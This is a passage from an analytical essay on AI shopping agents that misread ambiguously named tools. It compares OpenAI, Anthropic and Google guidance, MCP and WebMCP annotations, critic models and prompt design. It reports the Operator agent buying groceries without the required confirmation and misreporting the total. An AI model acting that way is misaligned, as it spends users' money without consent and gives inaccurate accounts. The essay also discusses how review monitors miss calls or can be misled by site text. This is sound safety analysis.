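OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) required an agent to agree with the user on the limits of its task, including what it could spend and when it had to pause for approval. The agent also had to minimize side effects such as buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files, especially when they were irreversible. In one sample conversation, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the agent suggests archiving them instead so that the user can get them back.

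The same version listed three situations in which an agent should lean toward asking before a potentially harmful action: an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, the user's message likely contains a mistake, or an instruction's origin is uncertain. These are all problems with instructions, so they don't cover a clear request to show the cart followed by a call to an ambiguous tool. OpenAI also told agents to consider whether a tool is trustworthy, but a tool with an ambiguous name like finalizeCart could belong to an honest shop.

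OpenAI published the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment where instructions do not cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and in practice. One difference is that users can now override the principle on controlling side effects, which has moved from the "root" level to the "user" level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but also reports an AI model's view that it has no practical effect, given what users could already do. The change does not affect the finalizeCart example, because the user there never told the agent to disregard side effects.

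Anthropic relies more openly on the judgment of its model, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to weigh an action's likely benefits against the probability, severity and reversibility of harm. They do not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. They also consider it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. This is close to the decision rule, which weighs p and L against c. But Claude has to estimate these quantities from its own reading of the tool. If it believes that finalizeCart displays a cart, it will see the probability and severity of harm as negligible and a question as unnecessary.

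Askell and Carlsmith say they would prefer fixed rules to judgment when errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical, or when there is reason to think that judgment may not be robust enough. The second condition arguably applies when a tool's name does not make clear that it might spend the user's money, even if the sum is small.

Google's advice to agent developers comes closest to dealing with ambiguous tools. Chrome for Developers (2026) tells them to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or a read-only label clearly indicates otherwise. To be cautious about finalizeCart, an agent that followed this default would only have to see that nothing rules out a purchase. However, an agent that is confident the tool is harmless may think the name is clear enough. The default also covers changes such as adding an item to a cart, for which few users would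 want a prompt. The guidance tells developers to request confirmation "as needed", so a person or model still has to decide which changes need it.

OpenAI has recently added a check on payments that depends less on the agent's judgment. OpenAI's release notes (2026) for 13 November introduce ChatGPT Wallet, which stores a user's card for purchases by ChatGPT's agent. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never sees the real card number. If the agent mistook a Wallet payment for a preview, the user should still be able to refuse it. But a shop that already has the user's card on file can charge it without Wallet, and finalizeCart is most dangerous at such shops. Wallet is also still limited to some subscribers in the United States.

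### Operator's egg purchase

In a February 2025 Washington Post column, Geoffrey Fowler described how the agent Operator bought something without asking him. He had told it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and had logged in to grocery services so it could search them. Logging in also gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

According to the column, which NZ Herald reprinted, Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. Fowler then walked away from the computer and, a few minutes later, got a purchase alert from a credit card app. The eggs were $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, the same figure given in the AI Incident Database. Operator reported a total of $19.68.

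Under OpenAI's policy, Operator should have asked before the purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. It did not say what had caused the mistake.

At least two explanations are possible. Operator may have known it was buying the eggs and failed to ask, in which case stricter requirements might have helped. Or it may have thought that one more click would only show the final price, which Fowler had just mentioned. In that case, a stricter rule about purchases would have helped only if Operator realized it was making one. The column does not show which explanation is right. Operator turned down an Instacart membership on the way, so it understood at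 least some of what the site was offering. Its wrong total suggests that it missed some of the fees, which Fowler thinks the checkout screen had obscured.

Fowler wrote that Operator "actively broke out" of its guardrails, but the account shows only that it bought the eggs and that no prompt appeared. A record of what Operator expected its last click to do would have been more informative. Still, OpenAI's word "occasionally" implies that this was not the only missing prompt. Operator was also using ordinary web pages, where it could see the checkout screen, while an agent that buys through a single tool call may not see one.

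### Published rates of asking

Figures on how often an agent stops to ask usually leave out the number that matters most for measuring g, though they can look like a measure of it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs most of its commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can affect. In its default mode, it needs the user's approval for anything outside the sandbox. In the newer Auto-review mode, a second agent reviews these requests instead of the user.

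In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In the default mode, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The snapshot shows that Codex asked three questions in 10,000 actions, but this doesn't establish g, the share of unwanted actions that the agent asks about. To calculate g, someone would have to go through the actions and count those that the user did not want. If there were only three and Codex asked about each of them, g was 1, but if there were 15, g was at most 0.2.

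Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer performed well in tests of dangerous actions. That is better evidence than the snapshot, but it may not carry over to shopping. A command to delete a folder usually names the folder and the deletion, so a reviewer can see the danger in the command, but a call to finalizeCart may contain only the ambiguous name.

The Codex snapshot and OpenAI's trial of Operator did not test ambiguous tools, and the ambiguous tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* did not involve them either. These studies therefore give no value of g for an agent that has misread a tool. The 0.2 used above is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

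### Checking by a second model

A second model can check an agent's calls, as in Auto-review or the "critic" that Chrome for Developers recommends. The critic is given the same ambiguous tool name as the agent, so it may make the same mistake, especially if both are copies of the same model or were trained on similar text.

How much the critic helps depends on how many misread calls it catches among those that the agent would have made without asking. The following figures keep the $80 order and assume that the user sees a prompt whenever either model objects:

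| Check | g | Remaining expected loss per call |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.20 | $1.31 |
| Agent and a critic that catches 10% of what the agent missed | 0.28 | $1.20 |
| Agent and a critic that catches 50% of what the agent missed | 0.60 | $0.74 |
| Prompt before every call | 1.00 | $0.16 |

Testing the critic on ambiguous calls in general doesn't show how well it does on the ones the agent missed. A critic that catches half of all ambiguous calls adds nothing if the agent already asks about that same half.

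When OpenAI launched Operator, it acknowledged that many of its layers of protection rely on machine learning models, in a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. OpenAI was writing about attackers, but several layers can also misread something in the same way when there is no attacker. Jones asked for a separate layer to test an agent's intent against the results, arguing that generative AI "makes stuff up". The same objection would apply if that layer were another language model with the same information.

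Critics are limited partly by design. Chrome for Developers says they typically do not see the untrusted content that may have tricked the agent, such as text an attacker has put on a web page. This makes them harder to manipulate, but they also lack the evidence that could correct an accidental misreading.

The page is probably the most useful evidence. A screenshot from just before the call might show a delivery address, a saved card and a button labelled "Place order". It might also show that the cart is already on the screen. A tool that only displayed the cart would then have little purpose, so the critic should doubt the harmless reading.

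The page may also show a total. If it shows $80 next to a saved card, a critic can estimate how much the user could lose and recommend a prompt without deciding what "finalize" means. The same call is much less of a concern if the cart is empty or the shop has no way to charge the user.

Reading a tool's code could sometimes show whether it completes an action. Because a WebMCP tool's function runs in the user's browser, the browser could in principle let the critic read it. If the function only opens the cart page, the call is probably safe. Perhaps more often, the function sends a request to the shop's server, where the critic can't read the code that charges the card. The address of the request might still be a clue, for example if it ends in "orders/create". If an MCP tool runs on a company's server, the critic normally couldn't read its code unless the company had published it.

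Giving the critic more evidence also gives attackers more ways to influence it. For example, a dishonest shop could write on its page that finalizeCart never places an order. One way to limit this risk is to let evidence from the site add a confirmation prompt but never remove one. A shop could still trigger unnecessary prompts, but it has little reason to do so.

A developer could also change the critic's question from "Does this call match the user's request?" to "Could this call spend money or send something, on any reasonable reading of its name?" The new question directs the critic to the dangerous reading rather than encouraging it to find a harmless one. Shi and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they asked their model whether a description and its code were inconsistent, rather than consistent. But that model could read the code, so the effect might be smaller for a critic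 that sees only the tool's name.

A second model can catch a dangerous call only if the call reaches it. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the reviewer considers calls to MCP tools only when the tool's annotations or the approval settings require approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those the reviewer should block, but Codex skips the review for any call that its policy already allows. A call to a tool with a wrong or missing label could therefore go through unreviewed, even if the reviewer would have recognized the danger.

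### The case for trusting the agent

There is still a good case for leaving the decision to the agent. Operator was an early product, and models have improved a great deal since. Unlike a fixed rule that requires confirmation before every call to certain tools, a strong model can take into account that shops often save cards, that "finalize" usually describes the last step of a process, and that the cart is already on the screen.

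The agent also only has to notice that the name finalizeCart doesn't make clear whether the tool completes the purchase, and a developer can tell it to ask in that case. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar balance, in which agents fill in missing details themselves but carefully control their real-world effects.

Better models may also make fewer mistakes, which could matter more than g. Suppose p falls from 2% to 0.2%. The remaining misreadings are likely to be the ones in which the model is most confident, so suppose g also falls, from 0.2 to 0.05. The expected loss on an $80 order is then about $0.15 per call, slightly less than the $0.16 that remained when p was 2% and the prompt always appeared. At this p, a prompt before every $80 order would cost more than it saved, so a user who cares only about expected cost could reasonably let the agent decide when to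 ask.

For the $2,000 flight, however, the same agent's expected loss is $3.82 per call. A prompt that always appeared would reduce it to $0.40, at a cost of $0.30 for the interruption. A reliable prompt can therefore still be well worth having for expensive purchases, even when a large improvement in the agent can make it unnecessary for small ones.

An instruction to ask when unsure also works only if the agent is in fact unsure. A developer could reduce this problem by having the agent ask unless it can point to something specific that shows the tool only prepares an action, such as a description stating that the user will confirm the order on the next page. A name that sounds like a review would not be enough. Chrome for Developers takes a similar approach. This would probably raise g, but also lead to more prompts before harmless calls.

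Developers have good reasons to avoid frequent prompts. OpenAI warned in the October 2025 Model Spec that if users had to confirm trivial actions repeatedly, they might start approving everything automatically. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who became frustrated with approvals and switched to a mode without enforced limits. But these pressures push models toward asking less. Developers can most easily remove the prompts before calls that look harmless, and a call to a tool the agent has misread looks harmless to the agent.

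### Evidence that would settle the question

An agent-triggered prompt spares the user some interruptions, so it can be the better choice even if g is below 1. The natural comparison is with a prompt before every call that might complete a purchase. In the best case for the agent, it never asks about a call that the user wanted. It then saves almost the whole of c per call, but it lets through an extra loss of p × d × L × (1 − g) by failing to ask about some of the others. It comes out ahead, to a close approximation, when

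g > 1 − c ÷ (p × d × L).

With c at $0.30 and d at 0.9, this gives:

| Unwanted action | p | Lowest g at which the agent should decide |
|---|---|---|
| An $80 order | 0.2% | Any, since no prompt is needed |
| An $80 order | 2% | 79% |
| A $2,000 flight | 0.2% | 92% |
| A $2,000 flight | 2% | 99% |

In practice, the agent will also ask about some calls the user wanted, so g would have to be even higher. These thresholds are far above the 0.2 used as an example, but a good model might reach them.

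To find out, a tester could give agents requests that clearly call only for preparation, and tools whose names could mean either preparing or completing an action. Names from actual sites, such as "checkout" or "submit_application", would be best, because invented ones may be easier or harder. Each tool would complete the action as soon as the agent called it. The tester would then calculate the share of runs in which the agent asked before going ahead, leaving out runs in which it found another way to do the task.

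The test would also need tools that are clearly harmless. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by asking before every call. And the tester would have to check each prompt's wording, because "Show your cart?" should not count as a warning about a purchase.

A small test could rule out a bad agent but could not show that an agent is very good. If an agent asks in every one of n runs, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails to ask in fewer than 3 ÷ n of such cases. Showing that g is above 91.7% therefore takes about 36 runs without a failure, and showing that it is above 99.2% takes about 360. Collecting 360 cases from ordinary use would take about 18,000 calls if p were 2%, which is a good reason to test with deliberately ambiguous tools.

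OpenAI could add such a test to the set presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). These tests measure how well models follow the Model Spec, which includes a principle on controlling side effects. However, an agent may recognize a test and ask more often than it would in a real shop. OpenAI's current rules require models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, but a model may not always comply.

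Records from real use would help with this. A company that runs an agent could report how many purchases users later said they had not wanted, and how many of those the agent had made without asking. It would also have to count the unwanted purchases that users stopped at the prompt, or g would look too low. The result would be approximate, because some users would never complain and others would blame the agent after changing their minds, but it would be more useful than OpenAI's statement that Operator "occasionally" failed to ask.

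## Can labels on tools replace the agent's judgement?

Software outside the model can show a confirmation prompt whenever a tool call meets a fixed condition, even if the agent believes the call is harmless. This is called a rule-triggered prompt. The condition could be that the tool's name is on a list, but a browser agent keeps encountering tools that nobody has listed. The rule therefore usually depends on an annotation, a machine-readable label such as "read only" or "consequential" that the tool's provider sets.

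A label lets the developer of finalizeCart, who knows that the function charges the card, decide whether it is consequential, so the agent doesn't have to guess. The developer can correctly mark the tool as consequential even without noticing that its name is unclear.

### MCP's four hints

MCP has had annotations since its revision of 26 March 2025. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, traces them to a proposal by Basil Hosmer of Anthropic. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, four of them describe a tool's behavior, and each has a default for when the developer leaves it out:

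| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify anything | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additions | True |
| idempotentHint | It is safe to repeat a call with the same inputs | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

Under these defaults, a client (the software that connects an agent to MCP tools) should assume that an unlabelled tool modifies things, possibly destructively. Clients most often use the hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. A client might run a read-only tool without asking, but show a dialog listing the files before a tool deletes them.

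The distinction between destructive and additive changes does not suit shopping well, because an order adds a record to the shop's system and deletes nothing. The blog advises developers to set destructiveHint to false for additive operations, so a developer could honestly set it to false for a tool that spends the user's money or sends email. If a client asked only about destructive tools, an $80 order could go through without a prompt even with an arguably correct label. Asking before every call to a tool that lacks a read-only label is safer, but then the user also gets a prompt for adding a lamp to the cart.

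### finalizeCart with three different labels

Suppose finalizeCart places an order as soon as the agent calls it, but the agent expects a preview. The outcome depends on the tool's label and the rule for confirmation prompts. The second rule below uses WebMCP's "consequential" label, which is meant for actions such as payments.

| Label on finalizeCart | Rule: ask unless the tool is marked read-only | Rule: ask if the tool is marked consequential |
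|---|---|---|
| None | Prompt | No prompt |
| Correct | Prompt | Prompt |
| Mistaken "read only" | No prompt | No prompt |

If a tool's label is correct, the user sees a prompt before an unwanted action even when the agent misreads the tool, so g (the chance of such a prompt in the earlier calculation) is 1. A mistaken "read only" label is worse than no label, because it removes a prompt that the first rule would have triggered.

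Labels are a good remedy for tool names that were always ambiguous, because a developer is unlikely to look at code that charges a card and call it read-only. They are a weaker remedy for tools whose code has changed. A function may have only displayed the cart when a developer labelled it, and a colleague may later have made it place the order for customers with a saved card. If nobody updated the label, the name and description could be wrong too. A developer could also mislabel a tool by copying the label from a neighbouring one such as viewCart.

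### "Destructive", "reversible" or "consequential"

In early May 2026, WebMCP's hints distinguished only between tools that read and tools that write, so saving an email draft was in the same class as sending it. W3C's minutes show that the group discussed a further hint on 14 May and struggled to find the right word for it.

Hofmann's examples were an email draft, a sent email and a calendar invitation. Developers who took the word "destructive" literally would not apply it to sending an email, which destroys nothing but is irreversible and may well be consequential. Huang thought the invitation could be both consequential and destructive. Hofmann suggested a label for actions "noticeable by other people", which would cover the invitation and the sent email but not the deletion of a user's only copy of a photograph.

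Hofmann leaned toward a "reversible" label. Huang thought a label about reversibility would cover every consequential action, along with some that are not consequential. For example, nobody can unsend an email that says "thanks", but few users would want to approve it first.

Farolino suggested that a developer could give the agent more context by putting the warning in the tool's description instead, for example by writing that a calendar event might be with someone important. Hofmann objected that the hint was meant for settings that trust the model less, where software might withhold certain tools from it, and not for the model itself. For finalizeCart, a clearer description would help the agent judge correctly, whereas a label would allow other software to act even if the agent judges wrongly.

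The group chose "consequential" two weeks later and decided that it would be false by default. W3C's minutes of 28 May mention a rough estimate, from a discussion between Farolino and Hofmann, that 90% of tools are neither destructive nor consequential. Hofmann warned that developers might forget the label, but also that users would tire of too many prompts. He acknowledged that the group lacked enough data to confirm that the default would work, and Farolino expected Chrome's trial to provide some. Huang argued against copying MCP and said he thought its hints had received little consideration.

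In guidance updated on 1 September 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) now recommends consequentialHint for "high-stakes or non-reversible actions", such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm. It recommends readOnlyHint for tools that change nothing. On this wording, a tool that sends email should have consequentialHint because sending is irreversible, but one that saves drafts should not. The developer still has to decide whether the calendar invitation tool should have it.

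*Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes the hint more strongly, as a way for agents and browsers to enforce mandatory prompts. Its example is a book_flight tool with consequentialHint set to true. In the Chrome tutorial where a user says a Delta flight "looks good" and the agent books it, a browser that enforced this label would have asked the user to confirm first. So the label can help when the request is ambiguous as well as when the tool is. It could also help an agent whose actions no browser checks, because a tool marked consequential probably does more than display a cart.

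### What happens when the label is missing

Under MCP, the default is that an unlabelled tool may be destructive, while under WebMCP the default is that it is not consequential. A developer can therefore omit destructiveHint on an MCP server and rely on the cautious default, but if they copy the tools to a web page, the same omission leaves finalizeCart with no warning. Copying the MCP label across would not help, because destructiveHint is not among the annotations that Klepper and Beaufort list, and browsers normally ignore fields they do not recognize.

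In Klepper and Beaufort's WebMCP examples, a developer registers a to-do tool without setting consequentialHint, and the list an agent retrieves shows the hint as false. An agent that sees "false" next to finalizeCart therefore can't tell whether the developer decided the tool was harmless or never thought about it.

Still, WebMCP's default avoids many prompts. To compare the two defaults, suppose 100 calls place $80 orders and 900 only look something up. Assume 35% of each kind go to tools with no label, 5% of the orders go to tools mistakenly labelled "read only", and all other labels are correct. As before, 2% of the orders are unwanted, users catch 90% of these when asked, and each prompt costs $0.30.

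| Rule | Prompts | Cost of prompts | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask unless marked read-only | 410 | $123 | $137 |
| Ask if marked consequential | 60 | $18 | $86 |

The cautious rule has a g of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for WebMCP's default, and prevents more losses. But its 350 extra prompts cost $105 and prevent only about $50 of additional losses, so on these assumptions WebMCP's default is better for $80 orders. For $2,000 flights, however, the same prompts would prevent $1,260 of losses.

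The comparison also assumes that unwanted orders are equally common whether or not a tool has a label. Developers who forget labels may take less care over names and descriptions, which would make misreadings more common for unlabelled tools. If more than about 4% of the orders through those tools were unwanted, the cautious rule would be better even at $80.

One possible compromise is to give the label no default. A browser already rejects a WebMCP tool that has an empty description, and it could also reject one whose developer has not specified whether it is consequential. Some developers would enter "false" just to get past the check, but others would stop to think about what the tool does.

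### A label with four levels

Issue 198 on the WebMCP group's issue tracker proposes that developers label each tool with one of four levels of human involvement. "None" is for tools that can safely run alone, such as a lookup, and "notify" is for small changes the user should hear about, such as a temporary display setting. "Review" calls for a preview or summary before anything becomes final, and "confirm" calls for explicit approval. A tool with no label would count as "confirm", which is closer to MCP's cautious default. The label would be advisory, so a browser could ignore it or apply a stricter policy.

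Under the proposal, a tool that drafts an email would have the "review" label, and one that sends it would have "confirm". With only the consequential label, the draft would be in the same category as a search, and the user might never look at it. For finalizeCart, "confirm" would be right if the tool places the order, and "none" or "review" if it only displays the cart.

But "review" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the tool only prepares something for the user to look at, as with the draft, or that the tool finalizes something and the browser should show a summary first. A developer might label a finalizeCart tool that places orders "review", expecting the browser to show the total first, while the browser's designers assume that a "review" tool stops at the preview. The agent could then still place an order that the user hadn't confirmed.

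The four levels also describe how the browser should respond rather than what the tool does. A developer can tell from the code whether a function charges a card, but has to guess how much supervision users want. In the May discussion, Hofmann said people tend to misunderstand labels and don't know what needs a prompt. A shop also has a commercial reason to prefer "notify" to "confirm", because some customers will abandon a purchase when asked to approve it. A label such as "charges money" would leave developers less room for such choices and let the browser decide how to respond.

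The proposal leaves open whether separate yes-or-no labels would be better and whether payments should have stricter rules that override a site's choice. Chrome has not adopted it so far. Klepper and Beaufort's page, updated on 16 October 2026, lists four annotations: readOnlyHint, consequentialHint, one for untrusted content and one for debugging tools. The debugging annotation came from a decision the group made in August, according to W3C.

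### How many tools have labels, and how many labels are right?

There is little evidence on either point. Dumbris describes adoption of MCP's annotations as slow, and the Model Context Protocol blog says coverage is uneven and many servers have no annotations. Neither gives a count. The blog attributes the uneven use partly to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to use a sandbox to limit what an agent can do, so they have little reason to spend time on labels. Businesses want more labels than MCP offers.

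Whether online shops' tools are labelled may depend on a few software suppliers. *WebMCP and Agentic Commerce* (Zufelt, 2026) cites a directory of nearly 200 sites with WebMCP tools. Many of the shops in it offer the same ten tools, including "get_cart" and "proceed_to_checkout", which suggests that they use one vendor's toolkit. If so, a careful developer at that vendor could label the tools correctly for all of those shops, but any mistake would also affect them all.

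Shi and colleagues found that an undeclared side effect was the main fault in just under 3% of tools with a description. This is the closest evidence on the accuracy of labels, because a "read only" label on a tool that changes something is a similar error. Labels could be wrong less often, because a yes-or-no label is easier to get right than a paragraph, or more often, because developers may give less attention to a field that few clients use.

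Researchers could use a code analysis like that of Adam and colleagues to find tools that are labelled read-only but write files. This would be harder for finalizeCart, because the code that charges the card is on the shop's server. A tester could instead call the tool on a test account and see whether an order appears.

"Consequential" labels would be harder to check, because people disagree about what the word covers. A tester could give several people the code for the same set of tools and ask them to label the tools independently. If they often disagreed about calendar invitations or small purchases, the definition would need to be clearer before anyone could say how many developers had applied it correctly. If shops applied the label differently, a user might get a prompt for a $5 order at one shop and none for an $80 order at another, and could wrongly conclude that the second call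 was safe.

### Acting on a label that may be wrong

When the developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Hosmer thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The MCP blog describes the outcome as a compromise. Every annotation is a hint, clients must treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server, and each client decides how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed. A web page's tools, however, become available when the user opens the page, without an installation step.

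Labels from an unfamiliar shop can still provide useful warnings. Wrongly marking finalizeCart as consequential costs the user $0.30 worth of time, while wrongly marking it as read-only could cost $80. It therefore makes sense for software to accept a warning from any site but a reassurance only from a site it has reason to trust. The documentation for agent-browser, a program that lets agents use websites' tools, includes a rule of this kind, under which a page's claim that a tool is read-only cannot bypass the confirmation policy of the software running the agent. An example extension that Chrome for Developers (2026) offers for testing always trusts a site's annotations. That is reasonable for showing developers what the labels do, but a product that copied it would skip the prompt for a finalizeCart tool mislabelled as read-only.

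A correct label also has no effect if the agent's software ignores it, and Zufelt notes that nothing in the protocol prevents this. In its tutorial, updated on 30 October 2026, Chrome for Developers tells sites to check authorization in their own code and not to rely on hints for enforcement. This returns some of the work to the developer, who may not realize that an agent could mistake the tool for a preview.

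Labels can also prevent a purchase without any prompt. Hofmann described a research mode in which an agent can use only tools marked read-only. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that about 17% of GitHub's users turn on its read-only mode. If a user asked only to see the cart, an agent in such a mode could not call an unlabelled finalizeCart. To choose the mode, the agent has to understand what the user wants, which it often does even when it misunderstands the tool.

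Software could apply the same idea to individual calls. Before each call, the agent would state whether it expected the tool to change anything, and the software would compare the answer with the tool's label. An agent that was sure finalizeCart only displayed the cart would answer "no". If the tool was labelled consequential, either the agent or the label would be wrong, and the software could stop the call. This check would work more reliably the more confident the agent was in its misreading. It would be less useful for unlabelled tools, because treating every missing label as a conflict would also interrupt ordinary searches.

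### Labels combined with a model's judgment

Magentic-UI, an experimental agent interface that Microsoft Research released in 2025, combines labels with a language model. Its developers label each kind of action as always, never or maybe needing approval. For actions labelled "maybe", the system uses a language model to determine from the context whether to ask the user.

These labels come from the people who build the agent, not from the websites it visits, so the user does not have to trust an unfamiliar shop. But the builders can only label general actions, such as clicking, and a click may open a menu or place an order. They can't know what a shop's finalizeCart does. If they mark calls to unfamiliar tools as "maybe", the model has to interpret the same ambiguous name that misled the agent, and if they mark those calls as "always", the user again has to approve searches.

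The combination can still be worthwhile if the model is reasonably good at finding the dangerous calls. In the example of 1,000 calls, the rule based on consequential labels let 35 orders through because the tools had no label. Suppose a model reviews the unlabelled calls and flags half of these orders and 5% of the 315 lookups for confirmation. This adds about 33 prompts, at a cost of $10. If the model flags half of the unwanted orders, the prompts prevent another $25 of losses. But if it misreads the same requests as the agent and flags only a fifth of the unwanted orders, the prompts prevent about $10 of losses, roughly what they cost.

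## Who should show the prompt, and what should it say?

Even when a label or a critic triggers a prompt before finalizeCart runs, something still has to write the question. If the agent writes it, the prompt will probably repeat the agent's misreading, and a user who only wanted to look at the cart will approve the call.

A prompt like this is worse than no prompt. In the example of $80 orders, it would add $0.30 to the expected loss of $1.60 per call without preventing any of that loss.

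### Two prompts for finalizeCart

A better prompt takes its facts from the system that carries out the action, which here is the shop's checkout software. Suppose the cart contains a desk lamp. The agent's prompt would read:

> Shall I open your cart for review?
> [Yes] [No]

A prompt built from the shop's data could read:

> Place this order?
> 1 desk lamp, $72, plus $8 delivery
> Total: $80, from your Visa ending 4417, as soon as you approve
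> Seller: Northside Lighting
> You can't cancel or return this order.
> [Pay $80] [Don't buy]

The second prompt states the effect in its first line and again on the button, so a user who skips the middle may still notice it. The total should come from the shop because the agent's figure may be wrong, as Operator's was when it bought the eggs. The line about cancellation shows how serious a mistake would be, which the agent often can't tell from the tool's description.

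According to W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2025), Vasilii Trofimchuk of the payments company Block wanted to add the list of items to what a browser's payment dialog shows and the buyer signs. He said that when an agent does the shopping, the buyer may pay for something they never accepted, and the seller may face a disputed charge. Nick Telford-Reed said that in regulated markets the user has to sign for the amount, currency and merchant. The items are still worth including, because an $80 total doesn't show whether the cart contains the right lamp.

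The agent has the user's request, which the shop lacks. The prompt could show it above the shop's facts, for example "You asked: 'Show me my cart.'" The user could then see at once that the request and the order don't match. The software should copy the user's exact words, since a summary by the agent could repeat the misreading.

If the shop supplies no facts, the prompt can at least admit this:

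> The agent wants to use "finalizeCart" on this site. The site hasn't said whether this places an order. It could charge your saved card.
> [Open the cart myself] [Allow] [Cancel]

The user may not know what the tool does either, so the first button matters most. It gives them what they asked for without making the risky tool call.

### Four places for the prompt

The agent's chat, the browser, the website and the payment service could each show the prompt. None of them has all the information it needs:

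| Place | Information about the real effect | Information about the user's wish | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chat | The tool's name, description and label, and perhaps the page | The whole conversation | It repeats the agent's misreading |
| Browser | The site's address, the tool's label and whatever facts the site supplies | Little, unless the agent passes on the request | It doesn't recognize the action, or it shows a dishonest site's text |
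| Website | What the code does, the items and the price | Only the call and its inputs | The developer assumes the user has already decided |
| Payment service | The amount, the payee and sometimes the items | Only what the agent passes on, or limits set earlier | The action doesn't go through the service |

The chat is the best place to find out what the user wants, since the user can reply in a sentence. But if the model writes the question itself, it could make the call without waiting for an answer. It is safer for software outside the model to hold the call and show a fixed dialog in the chat window. That dialog still needs facts from the shop, or it can show only the tool's name.

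Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes three points at which Google's browser agent asks the user. It asks before opening sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as banking or medical sites, and before signing in to a site with a password saved in Google's password manager. It also "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, to get permission or have the user take the next step.

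The first two checks would probably miss finalizeCart, because a lighting shop is unlikely to be on the list and a user who is already signed in would not trigger the sign-in check. That leaves the third check, which Parker compares to Chrome's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy Google is still improving. In Parker's example, the agent stops and offers a "Take over task" button. This kind of prompt is good because the user sees the shop's own page rather than the agent's account of it. But it works best when the agent clicks through the site, since a single call to finalizeCart may place the order without opening a checkout page.

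A browser could get better facts by asking the site. W3C's minutes of 11 December 2025 record the danger that a malicious site could take advantage of having its own text in the browser's trusted interface. Users may believe a false statement there more readily than the same words on a web page. The browser could reduce the risk by writing the sentences itself and letting the site fill in only certain fields, such as the total. It could also show the site's address, which the site can't choose freely. A dishonest shop could still give a false total, so the payment service should check the amount.

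When an agent misreads a tool by accident, the website is the best source of the facts in the prompt, even if the browser or the payment service displays them. But the website receives only the agent's call, which looks the same whether the user asked to buy a lamp or only to look at it.

### How a running tool can ask the user

In 2026, WebMCP's draft specification included a command, requestUserInteraction, that sites could use to prompt the user. Brosset lists it among the additions made since August 2025 and says it was meant to keep a human in the loop.

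When the agent called a tool, the browser gave the tool's function the inputs and an object representing the agent. When the function needed an answer from the user, it could call requestUserInteraction on that object, passing code that showed a question on the page. The function waited for the answer before continuing. The developer could write finalizeCart to calculate the total, show the order and charge the card only if the user pressed "Pay $80". If the user declined, the function could report this to the agent. The user would see the question even though the agent had expected a preview, because the shop's code showed it.

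The draft described the command in a few lines but had only a placeholder for the steps browsers should follow. The WebMCP group also had four objections to it.

The first is double prompting, where the agent asks the user for approval and then the site asks again. At $0.30 per prompt, this costs $0.60 per order. The site should skip its own question only if it can verify that the user approved this particular order at this price. A message from the agent that the user has already approved is not enough, because the user may have approved only "Shall I open your cart for review?", and the site would then be skipping the only accurate prompt. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes how to manage consent across parties as still under discussion.

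Huang's second objection, in W3C's minutes of 14 May 2026, was that pushing developers toward the command would force a particular user experience even when the user had already made a decision with the agent. This is a fair objection when the user has discussed the lamp at length and told the agent to buy it. It is weaker for finalizeCart, because the site can't distinguish that user from one who only wanted to look. Farolino suggested moving the information about user interaction from the tool's code to its registration. The agent could then learn before the call that the tool would involve the user, which might also make it doubt that finalizeCart was just a preview.

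In the same meeting, Benjamin VanderSloot warned that an abusive site "could be hammering away" with requests. He wanted a guarantee that the user would always see a request made during a call. Brandon Walderman reported a similar concern from Khushal Sagar about malicious pages that ask for attention too often, and thought a more structured mechanism would help. A browser could, for instance, limit each call to one question, which would still let an honest shop show the order.

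The fourth objection is that the user may not be at the browser. Some companies run the browser on a server, and the user follows along from a chat app or another program. A question on the page then appears on a screen nobody is watching. Walderman explained that the agent can't pass the question on because the page handles the interaction and the agent receives only the final result. Alex Nahas described a partial solution from the internet company Cloudflare, which gives the user a window into the remote page, but wanted a way for programs to handle the interaction.

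### The proposed replacement and the present state

Walderman proposed a new command, requestUserInput, on 9 June 2026. *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026) gives it three modes:

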